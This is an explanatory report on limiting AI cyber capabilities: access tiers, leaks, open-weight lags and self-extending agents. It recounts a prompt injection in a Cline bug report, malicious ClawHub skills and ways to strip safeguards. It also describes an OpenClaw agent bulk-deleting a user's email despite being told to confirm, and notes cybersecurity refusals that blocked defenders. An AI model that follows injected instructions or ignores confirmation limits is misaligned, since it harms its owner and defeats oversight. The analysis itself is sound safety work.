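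Anthropic also hasn't said whether it noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. The group would have been hard to spot, because someone building a website with a contractor's valid credentials looks much like a contractor testing the model. A monitor that searches prompts for signs of hacking would have found nothing. If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic failed the time-limited standard for every period that began on 7 April, and may not have known it. The restriction could still have served its main purpose of keeping the model from people who wanted to attack something, but Anthropic's public statements don't establish that it did.

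In June, the US government imposed export restrictions on the successor models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One unnamed source told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). The report was unconfirmed.

### How many people are behind a short list

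David Lindner, head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies then reported to be in the programme probably had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely.

The calculation from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose each person with access has a 0.01% chance of passing it to an outsider, and people act independently. The number of people per organisation below is invented.

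| Organisations | People with access in each | People in total | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 12% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 86% |

A developer can therefore admit four times as many organisations at no extra risk if each gives access to a quarter as many people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which absorbed Glasswing in October, now lets an organisation approve up to 75 people for one of the two less restricted tiers and up to 25 for the other. In Anthropic's console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. An outside testing firm has to apply for its own approval instead of using its client's.

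These rules might not have prevented the April incident. The contractor in Bloomberg's account was a supplier evaluating models for Anthropic, so the leak could have happened even if Mythos Preview had no customers. Anthropic could do all its testing in-house, but then fewer outsiders could check its claims about a model's dangers.

Anthropic also requires background checks and company-controlled devices for the two less restricted tiers. In its console, API keys for the most restricted tier must expire within seven days, and the other two tiers don't allow keys. Short-lived keys help against a thief who tries to use a copied key a month later, but they do little against an employee who misuses his own login, because he will have a valid login as long as he keeps the job.

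### Limits on answers and limits on tools

OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but testers vetted through OpenAI's Daybreak programme get more help. OpenAI was already screening security researchers in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

The dental clinic from the earlier sections could not have used Mythos Preview at all. It could use Astra to move appointments, and could also connect Astra to a shell, a browser or a payment interface. The public restriction on Astra limits the model's answers but lets the customer decide which tools to give it.

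Limiting answers makes some tools less dangerous. If the model won't write an attack program, the shell has none to run unless the user gets one elsewhere. But the refusal covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the clinic's patient records by mistake or paying the wrong supplier.

Anthropic has moved towards a similar arrangement. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models now block most cybersecurity work, but approved users in three tiers get fewer blocks. Defense Access is for tasks such as investigating a break-in or analysing malware (harmful software). Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test critical systems such as power grids or flight software, and Anthropic reviews their applications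 with the US government.

Anthropic measured the effect of the first two tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times with each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
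|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The same model completed 68% of the attempts once the blocks were removed. A stolen Red Team login is therefore much more useful to an attacker than a public account. The test doesn't show how well the blocks stop someone who disguises an attack as ordinary work, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did in 2025. The blocks can also hinder honest users, and Anthropic warns approved customers to expect some permitted work to be blocked.

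A few of the programme's conditions limit tools, but only indirectly. Organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access must have outbound network controls, which restrict the outside computers their machines can contact. If these controls work, they also constrain any tool the agent writes for itself, because the tool's traffic has to leave through the same network. However, the customer runs the controls and vouches for them in its application. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but conversation records may not show that somebody has switched off a firewall.

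The rules on outside customers are stricter. Suppose the dental clinic hires a security firm to test its booking system. The firm needs approval for its own tier and a second approval to use Claude for clients. Its staff may then operate the model and give the clinic a report they have reviewed, but the clinic may not send prompts or see the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the less restricted model themselves, so an approved firm cannot legitimately pass its access on to them. The firm can still choose its own scanners and other test programs, as long as it has permission to test the system.

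### Schneier's objection

Bruce Schneier, a computer security writer, thinks these restrictions mostly hurt defenders. His example in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. After OpenAI's models broke into its network in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with a leading American model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both refused because of their cybersecurity restrictions, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

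Schneier supposes that Hugging Face was "probably" excluded from special access because of its French origins. This is not very convincing, since the organisations Anthropic had added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. Hugging Face may simply not have been on the list. But a refusal in the middle of an attack is harmful whatever the reason.

He argues more broadly that a model can't become good at defence without becoming good at attack. Attackers can ignore everyone's rules by using an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which he considers a rival to the American models, while defenders who follow the rules meet refusals. He puts any remaining American advantage at a few months, and points out that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with a smaller model in a better harness. Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because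 a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced that it exists. But it does support the earlier finding that a developer can't judge a model's abilities from one harness.

The developers reply that an unrestricted release would help attackers immediately, while defenders need time to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that releasing such a model safely requires safeguards that stop misuse without blocking defensive work. By June, Anthropic had not developed such safeguards and knew of no other company that had. A developer that restricts access at first can also widen it later, but it can't undo a break-in that a wider release made possible.

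The disagreement depends partly on how much the best restricted model adds to what attackers can already get. Hugging Face's experience is ambiguous on this. It found a usable substitute, GLM-5.2, which suggests that attackers could too, and that the restriction harmed Hugging Face less than having no model would have. If GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos at the job, the restriction was more harmful to Hugging Face but also more useful against attackers. Schneier doesn't compare the two models on this task.

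His example also supports faster vetting, which would help defenders without removing the restrictions. Investigating a break-in now falls under Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for it within two days. That is a long wait for a company under attack, so defenders would need to apply before they need help.

A developer that vets defenders also decides whom to help first, and may choose badly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, did not have Mythos Preview in April, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The National Security Agency was already using it. Axios reported that organisations spent the following two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which favours those with the staff and contacts to lobby.

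### Wider access and slow repairs

Access has widened since April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, bringing the total to around 200. In August it made Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities available through security companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, largely to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, individual researchers and open-source maintainers with an ordinary paid subscription have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1.

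After the export order in June, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access to Mythos Preview, while some early testers kept theirs (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic's programme page doesn't give the number of approved users, so it is hard to tell how close the company is to reaching the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that it said in June would probably need such tools.

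The partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, this figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which 217 (about 0.6%) were labelled "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some of the reports were also wrong or unhelpful. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

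The count from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, probably understates the number of fixes. A maintainer may fix a flaw without anyone updating the record, and a partner that repairs its own private software may never disclose the fix. But even if the real number of fixes were twenty times higher, almost nine in ten of the reported findings would remain unfixed.

This weakens the case for a head start, because an unrepaired flaw is still there when attackers get a comparable model. It also weakens the idea that defenders mainly need more access. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching the flaws such models find. Many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches, but for open-source software a volunteer often has to decide whether a patch is safe to accept. The volunteer's backlog will grow if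 newly approved users send more reports without helping to review them.

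## Open-weight models, which anyone can connect to anything

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can download a model of similar ability. On 14 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 and promised to publish its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

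Z.ai published the weights in late August. Its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the model, because one company may download it many times and one copy may serve thousands of customers.

### What the developer loses

Suppose the dental clinic downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on a rented server. The clinic doesn't need an account with Z.ai, so Z.ai can't check the clinic's identity. The patient's request, the call to the appointment tool and the result all stay on the clinic's server, where Z.ai can't monitor them. If Z.ai fixes a fault and publishes a new version, the clinic can keep using the old one. If Z.ai learns that the clinic has connected the model to a payment interface, it can't cut off the clinic's access to the model.

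The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* stresses that developers permanently lose control of a model when they release its weights, since people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them unmonitored.

A hosting company has some control over people who rent an open-weight model from it instead of running the model themselves. The host can check identities, watch traffic and close accounts, much as OpenAI does. But the host, rather than the model's developer, makes the rules, and a user who dislikes them can switch to another host. Soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the routing service OpenRouter was offering it from seven providers (Willison, 2026).

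Users can also freely choose the harness. Z.ai, a competitor of Anthropic, ran half of the 16 published tests of its GLM-5.3 model in Anthropic's Claude Code.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers, whom it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Within days, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not delete them from people's computers. Because each approved researcher had received everything needed to run the model, one leak was enough to defeat the approval process.

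### What a licence can still do

A licence is most useful against large companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose in court. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that Z.ai's licence closely follows the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people use, change and sell software freely. The one condition Z.ai added is that a company selling access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially if its group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months.

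The condition exempts products that use the model inside their own features or harness. The clinic could therefore connect GLM-5.3 to anything without breaking the condition, even if it had $10 billion in revenue. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, has the plain MIT licence, which requires no review.

Moonshot set a much lower threshold for Kimi K3, requiring a separate agreement from any hosting business with more than $20 million in revenue. Other developers have set fewer conditions. According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), custom licences were common until DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and many others followed with MIT or similar terms in 2025.

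These clauses give the developer some say over companies that resell its model, as OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries does. A developer could also write a licence that banned particular tools, but it would have to learn of a breach from a lawsuit, a former employee or the offender's own advertising, because the model sends it no usage data.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A restriction on a closed model matters more if the best open model is far behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Epoch's earlier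 estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

AISI compared models only on cyberattacks. It gave them 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and long attacks to carry out by themselves on simulated company networks. The attack on the main network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The 2026 lags were shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had found in internal tests of models from most of 2025.

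| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its October finding. AISI treats its results from simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has only a few. The networks also lack active defenders. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and against assuming that open models will match the large jump it saw in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

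The true gap may be larger than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests could overstate the gap, because they often use open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly.

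The lag also depends on which part of an attack a test covers. On CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks under the longer time limit, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai did not list the American models among those it ran on ExploitGym itself, so the comparison is rough. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government testers found a similar pattern in Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on another exploit test.

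### What one developer's restriction buys

If open models trail by four to seven months and keep improving, a developer that restricts the most capable model of its day gains about that much time before they catch up. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so with that lag, the first open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between 7 August and 7 November.

Events have roughly matched this. GLM-5.3 appeared in late August. On 29 September, Willison quoted an assessment by Anthropic's security testers, who found GLM-5.3 still below Mythos Preview. They added that "a meaningful threshold has clearly been crossed", because GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all the tasks in question. Anthropic had an interest in both conclusions, since the first makes a rival look weaker and the second makes the danger look real.

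Several assumptions lie behind the estimate:

- Open developers continue to publish their best models. Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one of them has begun to hesitate.
- The lag on benchmarks equals the lag on whatever ability worries the developer. ExploitGym suggests that it can be longer for the hardest tasks.
- The lag stays about the same. It could grow if closed developers speed up, or if they manage to stop distillation.
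- Nobody offers the same ability sooner. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* notes that a British group found an OpenAI model already on public sale to be as powerful as Mythos. Anthropic's restriction would then have bought much less time, though OpenAI could still monitor its own customers.
- Attackers can afford to run the open model once it appears.

Money is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run in one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hobbyist with $500 could pay for ten runs with GLM-5.2, or about 420 with the DeepSeek model, which did not get as far into the network.

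A delay is useful if people act during it. Schneier thinks a ban can only postpone the problem briefly, and he doubts that the world has any way to agree on what to do in the meantime. Repairing software requires less agreement, but the maintainers' backlog under Glasswing suggests that six months is too short for much of that work as well.

### Mingbird: a harness for small models

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. People who want to run a model at home need a much smaller one, and small models often fail at tasks with several steps. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested how many of these failures a better harness could prevent.

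Mingbird is designed for models with one to nine billion parameters, running on a Windows computer with a consumer graphics card. Small models often report that a task is finished when the required file doesn't exist. Mingbird therefore checks the working folder, runs any tests there, and makes the model continue if something is missing. It also interrupts a model that keeps repeating the same tool call, and keeps its own instructions short because small models can handle less text.

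The main experiment tested four models, with about 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion parameters, in Mingbird and three other open-source harnesses. Each combination attempted 18 tasks, for 288 runs in total. The tasks required files that a program could check, and scores ranged from 0 to 1. Mingbird averaged 0.886, and the other harnesses averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405.

The smallest model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the other three harnesses. In those three, it stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes. Across all four models, Mingbird rejected at least one claim of completion in 40 of 72 runs, and 20 of those runs went on to produce every file the task required.

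Wang and Huang also switched off five of Mingbird's six completion checks on 18 new tasks, with three attempts at each. The average score fell by 0.152, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. This is better evidence about the checks than the comparison between harnesses, because the harnesses differed in many ways at once.

The researchers wrote both Mingbird, the winning harness, and the main set of tasks. They designed Mingbird for Windows and small models, and they describe its competitors as built around large cloud models and Unix-like systems. An independent test might find a smaller advantage, although Mingbird also came first or tied for first in all three parts of an outside benchmark. The results show that the smallest models can do modest office jobs with tools on hardware that many people own, but not that a 2-billion-parameter model can do something as hard as hacking a bank.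 No developer of a larger model can prevent small models from doing these office jobs by restricting its own API.

Mingbird has safety limits too. It confines the agent to a working folder and refuses some irreversible commands. But the owner can override these limits, and anyone can edit the code, which is public.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer could try to build a restriction into the model before publishing it. This may partly work for dangerous knowledge, but it is a poor way to keep the model from using tools.

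When the clinic's model writes "MOVE 4417 13 April 14:00", it is following an agreed format, as it does when it fills in a spreadsheet or writes a line of a program. A model that could not write commands would be useless to programmers, who are among its main users. Training it to ignore one tool would fail, as a filter on prompts would, because the clinic could rename the tool.

Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, and AISI notes that this often removes refusals easily. Retraining was hardly necessary for the open models in its study, because their safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

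Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives further training by someone who wants to remove it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained one of the stronger results by filtering texts about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them this material over 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and they did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

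The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This is a serious gap in the method as a means of control, because a harness supplies a model with outside information. The method also works only if the dangerous texts can be separated from the useful ones. A developer can leave out papers on viruses and still have a good programming assistant, but no comparable set of texts teaches tool use and nothing else.

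### Stolen weights

A closed model would be in the same position if somebody stole its weights. The developer might not know about the theft, because its own service would continue as before and a spy agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret. By contrast, the Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview used a copy on somebody else's computers, so Anthropic could have shut the group out once it found out.

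Large weights help defenders because they take longer to copy. Tencent's Hy4 Preview, an open model with 770 billion parameters, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. A thief copying a closed model of that size at 100 megabytes per second would need a little over four hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same copy would take 18 days, which would give security staff much longer to notice. The limit is less effective against an employee who can carry a disk out of the building.

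Anthropic announced such traffic limits among more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Controls like these may meet the cost standard for a criminal gang, but the announcement is little evidence that they would meet it for an intelligence service with a large budget and years to work.

### The case for open weights

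Supporters of open models often cite Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the logs held more than 17,000 recorded actions, including the real attack commands that had triggered the hosted models' safeguards. With GLM-5.2 on its own computers, the company finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and the stolen passwords mentioned in the logs never left its systems. The company recommends that other defenders have such a model ready in advance, but says explicitly that this is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

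Individuals meet the same obstacle. Matt Brown, a security consultant, said that restrictions on cybersecurity work were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he used GLM-5.3 to identify hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his own propane tank. An OpenAI engineer called the company's blocks on this kind of work largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them. A less honest person could also have gotten around a refusal by switching models.

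Customers who keep their own copy of an open-weight model also can't lose access to it at short notice or have it changed without their consent. Windsurf, which relied on outside supply, lost most of it at short notice in 2025. AISI lists stability among the benefits of open weights, along with privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and safety research that requires the weights.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, makes a political version of the argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his claim that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" in revenue, want the government to remove their open competitors. Closed developers do have a commercial interest in such rules, but that does not make their warnings false. Open models also give users only limited independence, since a company that has a copy of GLM-5.3 can use it indefinitely but depends on Z.ai or a few similar companies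 for a better one.

The two sides disagree most about speed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. An October result from Epoch supports Papadatos. GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

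The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when similar models are already available, because one more adds little for attackers and may help many defenders. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because nobody can take the model back if defenders are slow. A developer can give defenders early access to such a model, as Z.ai did for two weeks, but a hospital may need months to update its systems.

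## Agents that write their own tools

In the cases so far, people supplied the model's tools. An agent that can run code can also write its own, whether its model runs on the owner's computer or behind a developer's API. Anyone who approves tools in advance then has to deal with tools that didn't exist when they approved the list.

### How an agent extends itself

Suppose the dental clinic gives its assistant a shell as well as the appointment tool. A mother asks which Friday in the next six weeks has back-to-back appointments free for her two children. The appointment tool shows the free times for one day at a time and can't search for back-to-back ones.

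1. The model writes a short program that fetches the next six Fridays and looks for two free half-hours in a row.

2. The harness runs the program, which suggests 12:30 and 13:00. The clinic closes for lunch at 13:00. The model has the opening hours in its prompt, so it corrects the program and tests it again.

3. The model saves the program in a file with a short description: "Finds two adjacent appointments on a given weekday."

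4. A week later, a father asks for the same thing. The harness includes the description in the prompt, and the model calls the saved program instead of writing a new one.

The developer of a hosted model never sees the code of the appointment tool, but the code of the new program passed through the API when the model wrote it. In the father's conversation, the API carries only the program's description, inputs and result, so a developer that examined only that conversation would again have to trust the description.

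In 2023, researchers built agents that wrote their own tools. Voyager, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft by writing small JavaScript programs and keeping the useful ones in a library. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai and colleagues had a strong model write a tool once and a cheaper model use it on similar problems. Tools made this way can stay in use after a developer withdraws the model that wrote them.

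Later systems differ mainly in when they write tools and how long they keep them. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that writes and checks new tools during a task, and another that turns its accumulated experience into tools for future tasks.

### Live-SWE-agent

A shell and two pieces of text are enough for a model to start writing its own tools. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness of about 100 lines that lets a model type shell commands and gives it no other tools. The model receives a software project and a description of a fault in it. It then writes one command at a time and reads the output, with a limit of 250 steps or $3 per task.

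The researchers kept this loop and changed only what the model reads. In the opening prompt, they explain how to write a tool as a Python script, give an example, and ask for at least a simple tool for editing files. They also say that a tool can be specific to the current problem. After each command, the harness prompts the model to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

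Some of the resulting tools replaced awkward commands. The usual shell command for replacing text, sed, gives no warning if the text isn't in the file, so a model may carry on as if the edit had worked. One of the agent's editing tools printed a warning when the text was missing. A search tool showed the lines around each match, and kept its output short by skipping irrelevant folders and stopping after 20 matches.

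Other tools were much more specialised. While working on Open Library, a book-cataloguing project, the agent had to deal with test files in MARC, a format for publication records. Some were binary and couldn't be read as ordinary text, so the agent wrote a program that opened a record and printed the fields related to language. Xia and colleagues note that the need for this tool was not obvious at the start, so a person listing tools in advance would probably have left it out.

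The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table compares the original harness with the version that makes tools.

| Model | Solved with shell only | Solved with self-made tools | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04, then $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28, then $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56, then $0.68 |
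| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46, then $0.48 |

The gains are modest, between 3 and 5 percentage points, but they cost almost nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-agent, a harness with nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-made tools for viewing and editing files, solved 43.6% with the same model. The researchers took the SWE-agent figure from a public leaderboard, and a difference of 2.2 points is too small to show that self-made tools are better. The similar scores do suggest that a model can make adequate substitutes for tools that others decline to supply.

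Xia and colleagues then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. On 50 randomly chosen problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31 (62%) with no tool-making, 32 (64%) with the opening instructions alone, and 38 (76%) when the harness also prompted it to reflect after every command.

Better tools may not explain those six. The reflection raised the average number of tools per problem only from 2.92 to 3.28, and it may also have helped by making the model review its progress. The experiment did not test reflection without tool-making, which would have separated the two effects. The small sample probably also exaggerates the benefit, because the full method gained 14 points on these 50 problems but only 4.8 on all 500.

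Weak models can do worse when they are able to write their own tools. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, though Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful ones. Some earlier agents kept their changes but needed long and expensive preparation. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly edits its own harness and tests the results, cost around $22,000. It solved 53.3% of 60 problems, compared with 65.0% for Live-SWE-agent, which needed no preparation.

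### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw, the free agent program in Anthropic's subscription dispute, brought extensible agents to many more people. It appeared in November 2025 and runs on the owner's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including email, calendar, files, browser and chat apps. It can also act without waiting for a prompt.

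People extend OpenClaw with skills. A skill is mainly a text file that tells the agent, in ordinary language, how to use its tools for some job. A skill for the dental clinic might tell the agent to find patients who haven't visited for a year and email each of them a reminder. The owner can install a skill with one command from ClawHub, a public registry, and it becomes available in the next session. To keep the prompt short, OpenClaw lists the skills' names and descriptions and loads a skill's full instructions only when the model chooses it.

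Most available skills come from other people. Lin, Deng and colleagues write in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that OpenClaw requires explicit installation and a person's approval for new capabilities. They contrast it with Hermes, a similar program in which a background process writes and revises skills after conversations with the user. By default, Hermes does not run its security scanner on the skills it writes itself. The two programs differ less if the owner gives OpenClaw a shell and permission to write files, because the agent could then put a new skill in its skills folder itself.

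ClawHub grew faster than anyone could review it. Xiong and Zhang (*After the Party*, 2026) counted 33,399 skills on 20 March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June. Nearly 78% of the June skills had neither a star (a user's mark of approval) nor a comment. Of those they could analyse, 85% contained text suggesting at least one sensitive ability, most often running shell commands or using the network. Their program searched for patterns such as web addresses and words related to passwords, so a match shows that a skill mentions something sensitive, but not that it ever does it.

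Criminals had already exploited the registry. In late January Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, and by 5 February researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a lower figure of 335, perhaps from an earlier count.

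The skills stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI companies' APIs. A thief with a stolen key can use a hosted model through a real customer's account.

Many other skills were just carelessly written. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, the security firm Snyk found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of the skills it audited. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

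ClawHub now displays the results of three automatic scanners before a user installs a skill. To test them, Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers experienced in software security judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The most sensitive scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the least sensitive caught 22%. Of the skills that all three scanners passed, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March, and may differ for the whole registry. The reviewers also flagged skills for reasons less serious than malice, such as a risk to privacy.

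OpenClaw can do damage without a bad skill. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email in bulk anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. She had chosen to connect her email, so a list of approved tools would have included it.

Other people got OpenClaw without choosing it. An attacker planted an instruction in a bug report for Cline, a programming assistant whose makers used an AI agent to sort such reports. The attacker then exploited other weaknesses to get a harmful package into an official Cline update. Thousands of Cline users' computers installed OpenClaw with full access to the system, according to Krebs on Security.

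### What a list of approved tools leaves out

An owner can restrict an OpenClaw agent to a list of named skills, and a developer could ask its customers for a list of tools. Such a list is useful when each tool does one narrow thing, but much less informative once the agent can run code.

Live-SWE-agent's list would have had one entry, the shell, and would not have shown that the agent could work with MARC records. If an owner removes a search tool, a spreadsheet tool or a file converter from the list, the agent can write a replacement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool-making version cost 12 cents more per problem than the shell alone, so withholding ordinary tools does almost nothing to meet the cost standard. But code can't replace every tool. For example, a program written by the clinic's assistant can't pay a supplier unless the assistant has some way to use the clinic's bank account.

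Tools can also do things together that none of them can do alone. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three may read a stranger's email, follow an instruction hidden in it, and send the stranger the owner's private files, even if the owner had a good reason to approve each tool.

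The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If an agent has ten tools and can use the same one more than once, the number of ordered sequences of five calls is

10^5 = 100,000.

A reviewer who spent a minute on each sequence would need almost 1,670 hours, or about 42 working weeks. If the agent writes one more tool, the number of sequences rises to 11^5 = 161,051. This counts only which tools the agent calls and in what order, and each call can also have many different inputs.

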